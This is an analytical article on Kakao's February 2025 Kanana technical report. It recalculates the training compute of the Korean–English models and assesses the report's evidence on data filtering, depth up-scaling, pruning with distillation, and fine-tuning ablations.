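# Kakao's Kanana technical report on compute-efficient Korean and English language models

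## What is Kanana, and how did Kakao measure its training cost?

Kanana is a family of Korean and English language models from Kakao, the South Korean internet company behind the messaging app KakaoTalk. In February 2025 Kakao published a technical report, *Kanana*, on how its Kanana LLM Team trained models with 2.1, 9.8 and 32.5 billion parameters. The team claimed that the models outperformed others in Korean, matched them in English, and took far less computation to train than rivals of similar size. Anyone can check the computation claim with a calculator, because the team listed the size and amount of training text for each Kanana model and for most of the rivals.

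### Kakao and the release

KakaoTalk serves 49 million people, or 93% of South Korea's population, according to an article by two Kakao engineers and a Google product manager (Ryu, Kim and Kilaru, 2025, *An efficient path to production AI*). Kakao absorbed its separate AI research unit, Kakao Brain, in May 2024, KED Global reported. It presented Kanana at its developer conference on 22 October 2024. Kakao says the name combines "Kakao", "native" and "natural", and it gave the name to models, services and internal teams (Kakao, 2024).

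Kakao presented ten models at the conference. Three were language models, listed here from largest to smallest: Kanana Flag, Kanana Essence and Kanana Nano. The rest handled images, video, speech or a combination of these. Kakao had fallen somewhat behind in AI by then, and Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Unveils 10 AI Models... "LLM Optimized for Services"* (2024) described a company that preferred cheap models suited to its own services over competing on size. It also planned to use other companies' models where they worked better or cost less.

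Flag was not ready at the time of the conference. It finished training at the end of 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Also Joins Open Source AI... Releases Lightweight Model 'Kanana Nano'* (2025). On 27 February 2025 Kakao published the technical report, along with the weights (the trained parameter values needed to run a model) of only the 2.1-billion-parameter model. Outsiders could not run Flag or Essence at the time, so they had only Kakao's own numbers for those two models. Kakao called the release open source, a loose use of the term, since the licence on the model card, Kakao's *kanana nano 2.1b base* (2025), forbids commercial use. Kakao switched to a commercial licence with Kanana 1.5 that May (Kakao, 2025). By September 2026 its in-house models had up to 155 billion parameters, according to Kim's *Kakao Bets Big on 155 Billion 'Kanana' Units* (2026).

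### Parameters, tokens and tests

A language model is in effect a huge formula whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, a training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right tokens more likely. "8B" means a model has 8 billion parameters, and "3T" means 3 trillion tokens of training text.

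This long first phase is pre-training, and it produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. Further training on requests and good answers turns it into an instruct model. Kakao's team tested the two kinds of model on overlapping sets of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, in English |
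| KMMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge, in Korean |
| HAE-RAE | Answer multiple-choice questions about Korea |
| HumanEval, MBPP | Write short programs that pass a set of checks |
| HumanEval+, MBPP+ | The same kind of task with more rigorous checks |
| GSM8K | Solve school-level word problems in mathematics |
| MATH | Solve harder, competition-style mathematics problems |
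| IFEval | Obey instructions that a program can verify, such as a length limit |
| MT-Bench, WildBench | Hold up in general chat; another model grades the answers |
| LogicKor, KoMT-Bench | The same, in Korean |

An August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o graded all four chat tests. MMLU and KMMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

Kakao tested base and instruct models differently on benchmarks with the same name. Base models were given five worked examples before each knowledge question. Instruct models were given none and had to write out their reasoning before answering, and their reported HAE-RAE scores cover only the general-knowledge category. These differences explain why Flag scores 90.47 on HAE-RAE as a base model and 68.18 as an instruct model. The instruct version had not lost its knowledge of Korea, since it still scored 89.37 under the base-model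 procedure.

### How the models descend from one another

Kakao's team trained only two of the models in the family tree from scratch, and neither of them carries one of the three public names. (From scratch here means without anyone else's trained parameters. The team did borrow the architecture and the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, from Meta's Llama 3.)

| Model | How the team made it | Tokens in that step |
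|---|---|---|
| 8B | From scratch | 3T |
| 26.8B | From scratch | 3T |
| 9.8B, Kanana Essence | Added layers to the 8B model and trained on | 0.2T |
| 32.5B, Kanana Flag | Added layers to the 26.8B model and trained on | 0.2T |
| 4.5B | Cut down the 8B model and retrained it | 0.3T |
| 2.1B, Kanana Nano | Cut down the 4.5B model and retrained it | 0.3T |

Enlarging a trained model in this way is called depth up-scaling. Shrinking one is called pruning, and the retraining that follows is called distillation, in which the smaller model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a larger teacher model. The 8B model was the teacher for both smaller models in the table. As an experiment, the team continued pruning below Nano, down to 192 million parameters.

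The tree matters for the cost, because Flag spent most of its training as a smaller and cheaper model.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Kakao's team measured cost in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a chip carries out. It estimated them with a rule of thumb:

FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Training then works backwards from the model's error to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives the same formula and reasoning on its methods page, *Estimation*.

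The estimate is approximate because Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, and the computation that grows with the length of the input. Kakao's team writes only "model size" and does not specify which parameters it counted. For Nano, counting only the 1.86 billion non-embedding parameters instead of all 2.1 billion would lower the result by about 11%.

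None of the sums that follow come from Kakao. They are fresh arithmetic, which puts the token counts from the technical report's appendix into the formula. For Flag, each stretch of training has to go in at the size the model had at the time:

6 × (26.8B × 3T + 32.5B × 0.2T) ≈ 5.2 × 10²³ FLOPs

Kakao's team seems to have counted the same way. This method gives a combined saving for Flag and Essence of 11.06% compared with training both at full size on 3 trillion tokens, exactly the figure the team reports for depth up-scaling.

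| Model | Developer | Parameters × tokens | FLOPs (× 10²³) | Flag's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanana Flag | Kakao | 26.8B × 3T, then 32.5B × 0.2T | 5.2 | |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | LG AI Research | 32B × 6.5T | 12.5 | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Google | 27B × 13T | 21.1 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Alibaba | 32B × 18T | 34.6 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 8B × 15T | 7.2 | 28% |

*ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the same formula and gets the same Llama figure, 7.2 × 10²³ for an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens, though its table labels the model Llama-3.2-8B.

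### Did Flag cost less than half as much?

In its public announcement Kakao put the reduction in training costs at "over 50% compared to similarly-sized models through training optimization". It did not name the models. Counted in FLOPs, the claim holds against every model near Flag's size for which the team listed a token count. (A further rival, Aya Expanse 32B, has no listed count.)

The margin over EXAONE is the smallest, and it depends on how Flag's compute is counted. Multiplying Flag's final size by all 3.2 trillion tokens in the formula would give 6.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, which is 50% of EXAONE's total and would make "over 50%" narrowly false. It is correct to calculate the compute before and after the layers were added separately and sum the two, since the added layers did not exist for the first 3 trillion tokens.

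Essence meets that standard more easily. Training it took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, 63% less than EXAONE-3.5-7.8B and 78% less than Llama 3.1 8B. Kakao's team also writes that Flag took less compute to train than Llama 3.1 8B, a model a quarter of its size, and a similar amount to Gemma 2 9B and EXAONE-3.5-7.8B. The Llama comparison is correct. Gemma and EXAONE took 4.3 and 4.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, so Flag used over a fifth more than either, and "similar" slightly understates the difference.

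The phrase "through training optimization" is harder to defend. When two models have the same number of parameters, the formula compares only how many tokens they were trained on. Flag was trained on 3.2 trillion tokens and EXAONE on 6.5 trillion, which alone accounts for a 51% saving. Against Qwen2.5, which was trained on 18 trillion, the difference accounts for 82%. Depth up-scaling contributes the last few percentage points. Any developer can reduce compute by stopping training early, so the saving is an achievement only if the model is about as good as the others, which FLOPs don't measure.

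### What the formula leaves out

The total excludes trial runs, some of which were large. To compare sources of Korean and English text, the team trained Meta's Llama 3 8B further on six different mixtures of 25 billion tokens each. By the same formula, those six runs used about 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a little over 1% of Flag's total. The team also trained a 2.1B model from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, only as a comparison for Nano. That run used 3.8 × 10²² FLOPs, ten times the figure the formula gives for Nano. Ryu and colleagues describe training a 2.1B model from scratch, and growing the 8B model to 9.8B, to check that results from Kakao's usual chips carried over to Google's. The team also mentions small experiments that it used to choose its final data mixture, but doesn't give their number or size.

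Even counting all six mixture runs and the 2.1B comparison run toward Flag, its training compute is still 55% below EXAONE's. Unreported work would have to equal about a fifth of Flag's own total to narrow the gap to 50%, and that assumes LG ran no trials of its own, which is hard to believe.

Kakao also used computation to filter the data. It removed duplicates and personal information and ran quality classifiers over Korean and English web text, retraining the Korean classifier several times. It doesn't report how much computation any of this took. The omission matters more than usual because Kakao justified using less text partly by its careful filtering.

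For distilled models, the team counted only the compute used to train the student, so Nano's figure excludes the teacher's compute. The team applied the same rule to competing distilled models, including Gemma 2 9B, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Epoch AI, by contrast, also counts the compute used to train any pre-trained model that a developer used as a component.

The total also excludes post-training, which turns base models into instruct models, though this probably added little. The team used 1.2 million examples for the first step. Even at 2,000 tokens per example, one pass over them would be 2.4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the number used to pre-train Flag. The later steps, in which the model generates answers for a second model to score, are harder to estimate.

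The largest gap is between operations and money, because Kakao's team doesn't report hardware hours, the type or number of chips, or a price. It mentions dollars only in the introduction, in a general remark that training can cost millions. Chips also run below their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI estimates that large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of peak. At that rate, Flag would have needed between 290,000 and 480,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a common training chip that peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. This is only an illustration, as Kakao may have used a different chip.

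The same range could make the public claim false if "costs" means money. If Kakao's chips ran at 30% of peak and LG's at 50%, on the same hardware, Flag's 58% saving in operations would shrink to about 30% in chip time. If the efficiencies were reversed, the saving would grow to about 75%.

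## How were the larger base models trained?

Kakao saved computation mostly by training on less text, so the team needed good text. It filtered its web pages heavily, kept the best material for the last tenth of training, and then enlarged both finished models by adding layers. *Kanana* reports scores before and after each step, but the later comparisons change several things at once, so it is hard to attribute a gain to any one of them.

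### Collecting and repairing the text

The 3 trillion tokens came from English and Korean web pages, academic papers, encyclopedias, code, and instruction data (requests paired with answers). The team used only public sources and no data from Kakao's products or services, such as KakaoTalk conversations. The code came from the open datasets used to train the StarCoder models, and the team kept only files with a permissive licence.

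Ready-made copies of arXiv and Wikipedia were missing text and formulas. Researchers often split the source of an arXiv paper across several files. In the RedPajama dataset, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind most language models) had lost most of its text. It began partway through, with a passage on word positions, and headings such as "Introduction" and "Results" had only file names beneath them. An open copy of Korean Wikipedia had lost the formulas from its article on the Coriolis effect, leaving only a full stop where an equation should have been. Kakao's team improved the extraction software for both sources and processed the documents again. The team gives no scores for this repair, but it probably did no harm.

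For web pages, the team removed duplicates, discarded junk using rules of thumb and anonymized personal information. It then used a separate quality classifier for each language to select the better pages. For English, it used a public classifier from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a research project on training data. It found no good public classifier for Korean, so it built one, called the "edu filter".

### Why the Korean filter needed several rounds

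The edu filter uses FastText, a small, fast program that classifies text by its words. The team followed the recipe of FineWeb-Edu, an English dataset. In that recipe, a large language model grades a sample of pages for educational value, and a small classifier learns to predict the grades. The classifier then scores the whole corpus, because using the large model for this would take far too much compute.

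Trillion Labs, another developer of Korean models, describes a similar filter in its *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025). It used Alibaba's Qwen 72B to grade a million documents per language, then trained a smaller model on some of those grades. The smaller model reached an F1 score of 0.734 on held-out test documents. F1 combines the share of selected pages that are good with the share of good pages that are selected, and a perfect filter scores 1. A filter like this can be useful even though it makes many mistakes.

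When Kakao's team applied the recipe to Korean, most documents were rated uneducational. A classifier trained on such a sample can be right nearly every time by rejecting everything, and it sees few examples of what it should keep. The team therefore repeatedly added the educational pages from each round to the training examples and retrained the classifier.

The pages an early classifier picks will reflect its mistakes, and later rounds can reinforce them. The team doesn't report how many rounds it ran, what share of pages the filter kept or how often the filter agreed with human readers. The main evidence for the filter is the performance of a model trained on the pages it selected.

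### The data experiment

That evidence comes from six trial runs on Llama 3 8B, each using 25 billion tokens, half Korean and half English. The team tried three Korean sources: FineWeb 2 (which it describes as the largest open Korean corpus), its own web corpus, and that same web corpus after the edu filter. It paired each source with randomly chosen English pages from DCLM in one run and with high-quality ones in another.

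| English text | Korean text | MMLU | KMMLU | HAE-RAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3 8B as released) | None | 65.14 | 40.29 | 61.23 |
| Random | FineWeb 2 | 64.16 | 41.02 | 70.39 |
| Random | Kakao, unfiltered | 63.59 | 41.41 | 71.31 |
| Random | Kakao, edu filter | 63.47 | 43.60 | 74.89 |
| High quality | FineWeb 2 | 65.36 | 41.78 | 71.22 |
| High quality | Kakao, unfiltered | 64.80 | 41.96 | 72.59 |
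| High quality | Kakao, edu filter | 65.40 | 44.19 | 75.99 |

"Unfiltered" here means without the edu filter.

The filter raised the KMMLU score from 41.96 to 44.19 with high-quality English text, and by almost as much with random English text. HAE-RAE rose by about 3.5 points with either. Without the filter, Kakao's corpus was only slightly better than FineWeb 2 on the Korean tests and about half a point worse on MMLU.

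The team concludes that developers should put quality before quantity in languages with little text. Its experiment doesn't quite test that, because all six runs used the same quantity. The choice becomes hard when a strict filter leaves too little text for a run of trillions of tokens, and a test with 12.5 billion Korean tokens is too small to reach that point. Korean text is scarce, and Trillion Labs puts its volume in mC4, a common web dataset, at less than 2% of the English volume. *KORMo* (2025), from KAIST and SeoulTech, describes a different way around the shortage, in which language models wrote 68.74% of the Korean text for a 10.8-billion-parameter model. KORMo's developers also released their data, code and training logs.

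### Does English knowledge transfer to Korean?

The team also concludes from the same experiment that "knowledge from English data transfers to Korean." Replacing random English pages with high-quality ones raised KMMLU by 0.76 points when the Korean text came from FineWeb 2, by 0.55 with Kakao's unfiltered corpus and by 0.59 with the filtered one. The edu filter added about 2.2 points, three to four times as much. The team reports one score per mixture and no margin of error, but better English text raised scores on both Korean tests with all three Korean sources, so the effect is probably real, though small.

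The KMMLU gain may also come from reduced forgetting rather than a transfer of knowledge. Llama 3 8B started with an MMLU score of 65.14. Training on random English pages lowered the score to between 63.47 and 64.16, while high-quality pages kept it between 64.80 and 65.40, so the better English text mostly stopped the model from forgetting what it already knew. The gain of 0.8 to 1.3 points on HAE-RAE is even harder to explain by transfer, because better-selected English web pages seem unlikely to contain many more facts about Korea.

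The team calls English "a primary source of diverse and high-quality knowledge" even when the Korean text is well filtered. The experiment can't support that claim because no run changed the proportion of English.

Trillion Labs has better evidence that languages help each other, some of it in the opposite direction, from Korean to English. It trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and repeated the run with only the better half of its Korean documents. The score on HellaSwag, an English test of common sense, rose from 39.9 to 44.0, a bigger gain than on the Korean version (37.0 to 39.2). Kakao's Korean filter had a smaller effect, changing the MMLU score by −0.12 points in one comparison and +0.60 in the other.

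Asking a model the same questions in both languages comes much closer to measuring transfer between them than a half-point change in KMMLU does. When Trillion's 7-billion-parameter model answered a question correctly in English, it also answered the Korean version correctly 77.5% of the time, compared with 67.7% for Llama 3.1. Only about a tenth of the Trillion model's training text was Korean. Some of those matches will be lucky guesses or facts the model learned separately in each language.

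### Architecture and settings

Kakao's team borrowed Llama 3's design so that it could concentrate on data, but used none of its parameters or outputs in training Kanana. (The data experiment did start from Llama 3, but that model was only a test bed.) These are the main settings:

| Setting | Kakao's choice |
|---|---|
| Architecture and tokenizer | Llama 3 |
| Maximum input length | About 8,000 tokens |
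| Weight decay | 1 × 10⁻⁴, independent of the learning rate |
| Z-loss coefficient | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Peak learning rate and batch size | A scaling law from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer |
| Learning-rate schedule | DeepSeek's multi-step schedule |

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. Larger runs need smaller steps. According to DeepSeek's scaling law, as Trillion Labs gives it, the best learning rate is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.125. The 26.8B model used 3.35 times as much compute as the 8B model, so by this law its peak learning rate should have been about 14% lower.

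Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which stops any of them from growing too large. PyTorch, the standard software library, multiplies the shrinkage by the learning rate. Kakao's team kept the two separate, which let it use one weight decay value for every model size. Z-loss similarly adds a small penalty when the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities drift away from a normal range. The team chose both settings to keep training stable.

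Kanana borrowed Llama 3's tokenizer, which splits Korean into more pieces than a specialized one would, so the models process Korean less efficiently. Trillion Labs designed its own tokenizer with 24,552 Korean entries, and its model processed Korean text over 35% faster as a result. Kakao later designed its own for Kanana-2, a successor, and *kanana 2 30b a3b thinking* reports an efficiency gain of over 30% on Korean. Kakao has since adopted an 8-bit number format, in place of the usual 16 or 32 bits, to make training cheaper.

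### Two stages

Staged pre-training uses large amounts of mixed-quality text first and better-selected text at the end. Kakao's 8B model trained on 2.7 trillion tokens in stage 1 and 300 billion in stage 2. For stage 2, the team used its classifiers to set aside the best text in each category, tested candidate datasets in short training runs, then compared several mixtures and chose the best. It trained the 26.8B model with the same recipe, without searching for a new mixture.

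| Test | 8B after stage 1 | 8B after stage 2 | 8B gain | 26.8B gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.48 | 64.22 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| KMMLU | 45.51 | 48.30 | 2.79 | 4.78 |
| HAE-RAE | 77.27 | 83.41 | 6.14 | 3.48 |
| HumanEval | 23.78 | 40.24 | 16.46 | 18.90 |
| MBPP | 35.80 | 51.40 | 15.60 | 14.40 |
| GSM8K | 35.03 | 57.09 | 22.06 | 9.71 |
| Average | 46.81 | 57.44 | 10.63 | 8.69 |

Training on a tenth of the tokens produced an impressive rise of more than ten points, 85% of it from code and mathematics. English general knowledge barely changed. One likely reason is the instruction data, which the team added because other developers had found it useful at the end of pre-training. Its requests with worked answers resemble GSM8K problems and programming tasks. The team removed test questions from this data, but familiarity with the format would help even if the model had not seen the answers.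 The 26.8B model gained less than half as much on GSM8K, perhaps because it started from a much higher score (57.77).

The table can't show how much of the gain came from better text, because no run kept the stage 1 mixture for another 300 billion tokens. Some of the gain could have come from the 11% more training, or from the multi-step schedule, which lowers the learning rate during training. Scores tend to rise when the learning rate falls, regardless of the text. The team doesn't specify whether it chose the mixture by its scores on these same six tests. If it did, that would also inflate the result a little.

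The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* includes the controls that Kakao left out. Trillion Labs also used 90% of its model's training tokens in stage 1. It then trained several versions from a checkpoint at 1.8 trillion tokens for another 20 billion tokens each, adding one change at a time, and tested them on translated MMLU questions. The baseline kept the high learning rate.

| Change, added to those above it | Gain in English | Gain in Korean |
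|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate, same text | 3.75 | 0.50 |
| Higher-quality text | 4.25 | 1.00 |
| More multilingual text, mathematics and code | 2.25 | 3.25 |

In English, the lower learning rate alone produced over a third of the total gain. In Korean it did little, and most of the improvement came from changing the mixture's proportions. These shares come from another model and cover only knowledge questions, so they can't be used to correct Kakao's figures. But they suggest that the new mixture accounts for a larger share of Kakao's gains in Korean than in English.

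### Adding layers to a trained model

A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer revises the numbers that represent a text before passing them on. Depth up-scaling makes the stack taller by reusing layers that have already been through training. The method comes from Upstage, another South Korean company, where Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, turned a 32-layer model into a 48-layer one:

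1. Copy the 32-layer model.
2. Remove the last 8 layers of the original and the first 8 of the copy, which leaves 24 in each.
3. Stack the copy on top of the original.
4. Train the new 48-layer model further.

The new model runs through layers 1 to 24 and then 9 to 32, so the middle layers appear twice. This creates a mismatch at the join, where layer 9 receives the output of layer 24 although it was trained on the output of layer 8. Stacking two complete copies would create a larger mismatch, since layer 1 would have to follow layer 32. Scores still drop at first, but Kim and colleagues saw them recover quickly with further training. They removed 8 layers from each copy mainly because of hardware limits and had not established that 8 was the best number.

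SOLAR 10.7B started from the parameters of Mistral 7B and averaged 66.04 on six English tests, against 60.97 for Mistral 7B itself. The SOLAR 10.7B paper presents this as proof that depth up-scaling works. But it doesn't report results for a version of Mistral 7B trained on the same additional text, so the extra training could explain part of the difference.

Kakao used the method more cautiously than Upstage, enlarging its two models by a little over a fifth, while Upstage enlarged its model by about half. Kakao doesn't report how many layers it added or which ones it copied. The further training used 200 billion tokens, half from each stage's data mixture.

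| Test | Gain, 8B to 9.8B (Essence) | Gain, 26.8B to 32.5B (Flag) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.39 | 3.41 |
| KMMLU | 2.37 | 3.06 |
| HAE-RAE | 1.57 | 2.02 |
| HumanEval | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MBPP | 2.20 | 1.80 |
| GSM8K | 6.52 | 2.57 |
| Average | 2.66 | 2.14 |

(The HumanEval scores are identical to two decimal places before and after, in both pairs. That could be chance, but a copying error would look the same.)

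Kakao's team credits the added layers with these gains, but its comparison has the same problem as Upstage's, because the smaller models never received the extra 200 billion tokens. A fair comparison would give the smaller models the same extra compute, enough to train the 8B model on about 245 billion more tokens. Without that run, the gains can only be attributed to the added layers and the additional training together.

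Some indirect evidence suggests that the added layers helped. In stage 2, training on 300 billion tokens of the team's best text raised MMLU by less than a point at either size. After the enlargement, training on 200 billion tokens of partly weaker text raised it by 3.4 points in both models. More training alone probably wouldn't have done that, unless restarting the learning-rate schedule has a larger effect than expected. The Korean scores don't show the same pattern, since KMMLU rose more in stage 2 than after the enlargement.

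### What the added layers saved

The team's 11.06% saving from depth up-scaling comes from a short sum. The factor of six in the cost formula cancels out, leaving billions of parameters multiplied by trillions of tokens. The two starting models have 34.8 billion parameters together, and the two enlarged ones have 42.3 billion:

- Kakao's route: 34.8 × 3 + 42.3 × 0.2 = 112.86
- From scratch at full size: 42.3 × 3 = 126.9
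- Saving: 1 − 112.86 ÷ 126.9 = 11.06%

By this method of counting, up-scaling took 7.5% of the compute Kakao used (42.3 × 0.2 = 8.46, out of 112.86). The team instead reports only about 6.67% of the total compute "across the entire training procedure", a harmless error that comes from dividing by the 126.9 that training from scratch would have used.

The 11.06% compute saving is a conservative figure in one respect, because it compares training on 3.2 trillion tokens per model with training from scratch on only 3 trillion. With equal token counts, the saving would be 16.6%. Kakao never trained a 9.8B or 32.5B model from scratch, so whether its method reduced quality is unknown.

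## How were the small model and the instruct models made?

Kakao's team made Nano by pruning its 8B model in two rounds, with distillation after each. Nano clearly beat a model of the same size trained from scratch. It also took less computation to make, but the reduction was closer to 40% than to the 90% that the token counts suggest. The team turned its base models into instruct models by training them on 1.2 million example requests, then in two more rounds on better and worse answers. Some of the examples dealt with safety, but the team reports no safety test.

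### How to shrink a trained model

The method comes from the chip maker Nvidia. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) cut a 15-billion-parameter model down to 8 billion and then 4 billion parameters, and called the resulting models Minitron.

A transformer can lose whole layers, or it can keep its layers and become narrower. Three kinds of part set its width. Embedding channels are the positions in the list of numbers that represents each token as it moves through the layers. Feed-forward neurons process each token separately, and attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Nvidia's procedure for narrowing a model runs as follows:

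1. Run 1,024 samples of text through the trained model and record how strongly each channel, neuron and head responds.
2. Combine the responses into one score for each part, and rank the parts.
3. Delete the lowest-ranked parts.
4. Train the smaller model to match the output probabilities of the original.
5. To go smaller still, repeat the process on the smaller model, keeping the original as the teacher.

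The scoring takes little memory or computation because it only requires running the samples through the model. Older methods also worked backwards from the model's errors, which takes far more of both.

Narrowing a model worked better than removing layers. After a short retraining, Nvidia's narrowed model had a prediction error of 2.049, compared with 2.155 for one with layers removed, even though the narrowed model had fewer parameters. Kakao therefore added layers when it enlarged its models and narrowed them when it needed smaller ones.

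Step 4 is the distillation. Ordinary training tells a model only which token came next, while a teacher supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training program measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over the vocabulary:

KL = Σ p(teacher) × log [ p(teacher) ÷ p(student) ]

The divergence is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher gives two possible tokens 70% and 30%, a student that gives them 50% each has a divergence of 0.08, and one that gives them 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.15. Kakao's team used this divergence as the only training signal, as Nvidia recommends.

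Pruning without distillation did badly in Nvidia's tests. A pruned 4B model that went through ordinary training on 150 billion tokens scored 24.57 on MMLU, no better than guessing. With distillation and only 100 billion tokens, to allow for the teacher's computation, the score was 37.81. Cutting in two steps instead of one raised it to 42.45. (By the rule of thumb for FLOPs, the teacher's work would have entitled the undistilled model to about 225 billion tokens. That probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since a 4B model trained from scratch scored only 26.24 after 400 billion.)

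### Kakao's changes

To compare several scoring rules, Kakao's team used each one to prune to the same 1.3-billion-parameter design, then trained the pruned model on 25 billion tokens. The test results are averages over the six base-model tests.

| Scoring rule | Average |
|---|---|
| Kakao's final version | 36.41 |
| Different signal for scoring neurons | 36.04 |
| Simple averages when combining samples | 35.65 |
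| Root of summed squares along each sample, in place of an average | 34.25 |
| No alignment when removing query heads | 20.13 |
| No summing of scores across layers | 13.81 |

A model that guessed on the three multiple-choice tests and failed everything else would average about 12, so the last version had lost almost all its ability. This is probably because all layers read from and write to the same embedding channels. A channel that matters little in one layer may be vital in another, so its importance can only be judged by summing its scores across layers. Muralidharan and colleagues already did this, so Kakao's contribution here was to measure how much the step matters.

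Kakao added the alignment of query heads. In Llama 3's design, query heads are divided into groups, and the heads in each group share one set of keys and values. The model compares a token's queries with the keys of earlier tokens to decide how much weight to give their values. If pruning takes three heads from one group and none from the next, the remaining heads no longer line up with the keys and values they trained with, so Kakao's team removes the same number from every group.

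The team also tested which shape of small model works best. At 0.96 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, a model with 24 query heads averaged 32.81, while one with 16 heads and more neurons averaged 28.71. When shrinking the model from 4.5B to 2.1B, the team used a single table both to turn tokens into numbers and to turn numbers back into token scores. This saved roughly 0.2 billion parameters and did no visible harm, with an average of 44.88 compared with 44.45 for separate tables.

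The team used its stage 2 text for distillation of Nano and the 4.5B model. Models below 2 billion parameters did better with more general English text in the mixture. In a trial with the 1.3B model, the extra English raised MMLU from 39.52 to 44.00, KMMLU from 26.65 to 33.90 and HAE-RAE from 49.77 to 62.42.

Unlike the earlier data experiment, this trial changed the proportion of English, so it is better evidence that English text helps with Korean. But the model could hardly have learned enough facts about Korea from English pages to gain 12 points. More probably, general text helped the damaged model recover knowledge its parent model already had.

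### Nano against a model trained from scratch

| Test | Nano, distilled on 0.3T tokens | Same design, from scratch on 3T |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.83 | 50.66 |
| KMMLU | 44.80 | 36.61 |
| HAE-RAE | 77.09 | 68.74 |
| HumanEval | 31.10 | 24.45 |
| MBPP | 46.20 | 41.60 |
| GSM8K | 46.32 | 36.69 |
| Average | 50.06 | 43.13 |

*Kanana* describes this as better performance "at one-tenth of the data size". That figure counts only the data from the last round of training and leaves out the data used to train the 4.5B and 8B models that Nano was derived from.

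The compute figure has the same gap. For every token the student trains on, the teacher also has to process that token to produce its probabilities, which takes about two operations per parameter. The sum below is this report's calculation, not Kakao's. It adds the intermediate model and the teacher's work, assuming 300 billion tokens for each round.

| Step (FLOPs × 10²¹) | Training the student | Running the 8B teacher | Total |
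|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 4.5B | 8.1 | 4.8 | 12.9 |
| 4.5B to 2.1B | 3.8 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| Both rounds | 11.9 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| 2.1B from scratch | 37.8 | | 37.8 |

The full chain took about 2.2 × 10²² FLOPs, 43% less than the 3.8 × 10²² for training from scratch. In the last round, running the teacher took more compute than training Nano. Storing the teacher's outputs from the first round and reusing them on the same text would have raised the saving to 56%, but the team doesn't mention doing this.

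Nano still performed better with a little over half the computation, and Kakao also got a good 4.5B model in the process. This is a strong result, but the reduction in computation is much smaller than 90%.

Adding the cost of training the teacher would reverse the comparison. The 8B model took 1.44 × 10²³ FLOPs, which would bring the total to more than four times the cost of training from scratch. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested this trade-off at Apple with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that training a teacher just to distill one student always gives a worse model than spending the same compute on ordinary training. Distillation can pay off when the teacher already exists or has other uses. Kakao needed its 8B model for Essence anyway, so leaving out the teacher's training is reasonable. (Apple's students weren't cut from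 their teachers, so the result may not carry over exactly.)

### How much Korean knowledge survived?

Kakao's team kept shrinking the model below Nano's size and reports that each step preserved "87-99% of KMMLU score at only 50% of the model size". The range is correct, but guessing would score about 25 on KMMLU, so subtracting 25 points from each score gives a better idea of how much knowledge each model kept.

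| Model | KMMLU | Share of the previous model's score | Share after subtracting 25 points from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 48.30 | | |
| 4.5B | 48.09 | 99.6% | 99% |
| 2.1B | 44.80 | 93% | 86% |
| 1.3B | 39.91 | 89% | 75% |
| 635M | 34.60 | 87% | 64% |
| 385M | 31.70 | 92% | 70% |
| 192M | 30.16 | 95% | 77% |

After the first cut, Nano kept 85% of the 8B model's above-chance score with about a quarter of its parameters. The losses grew quickly with further cuts, and the smallest model kept only 22%. Its scores of 26.11 on MMLU and 19.71 on HAE-RAE are about what guessing would produce, so the 95% in its row means very little. Kakao still found the method useful enough to build its 1.3B model of July 2026 the same way, according to the model card for *kanana-2-1.3b-instruct*.

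### Teaching the models to answer

All three named models then went through post-training. The team collected 1.2 million examples in Korean and English: 492,000 on code, 260,000 on mathematics, 230,000 on following instructions, 120,000 of general chat and 96,000 on safety. The requests came from public datasets and human contributors. The team doesn't say who or what wrote the answers.

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the example answers token by token. To measure what each kind of data contributed, the team left out one kind at a time. In this table, 1.00 is the score with all kinds included.

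| Left out | MT-Bench | IFEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Code | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Each kind of data matters a lot for its own tests. The team also says that no kind hurts results on the other tests, which is slightly too strong, since leaving out the instruction-following data raised MATH scores by 7% and HumanEval+ scores by 6%. These are single runs, so the differences could be noise. The team didn't report a run without the safety data.

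### The reward model and its judge

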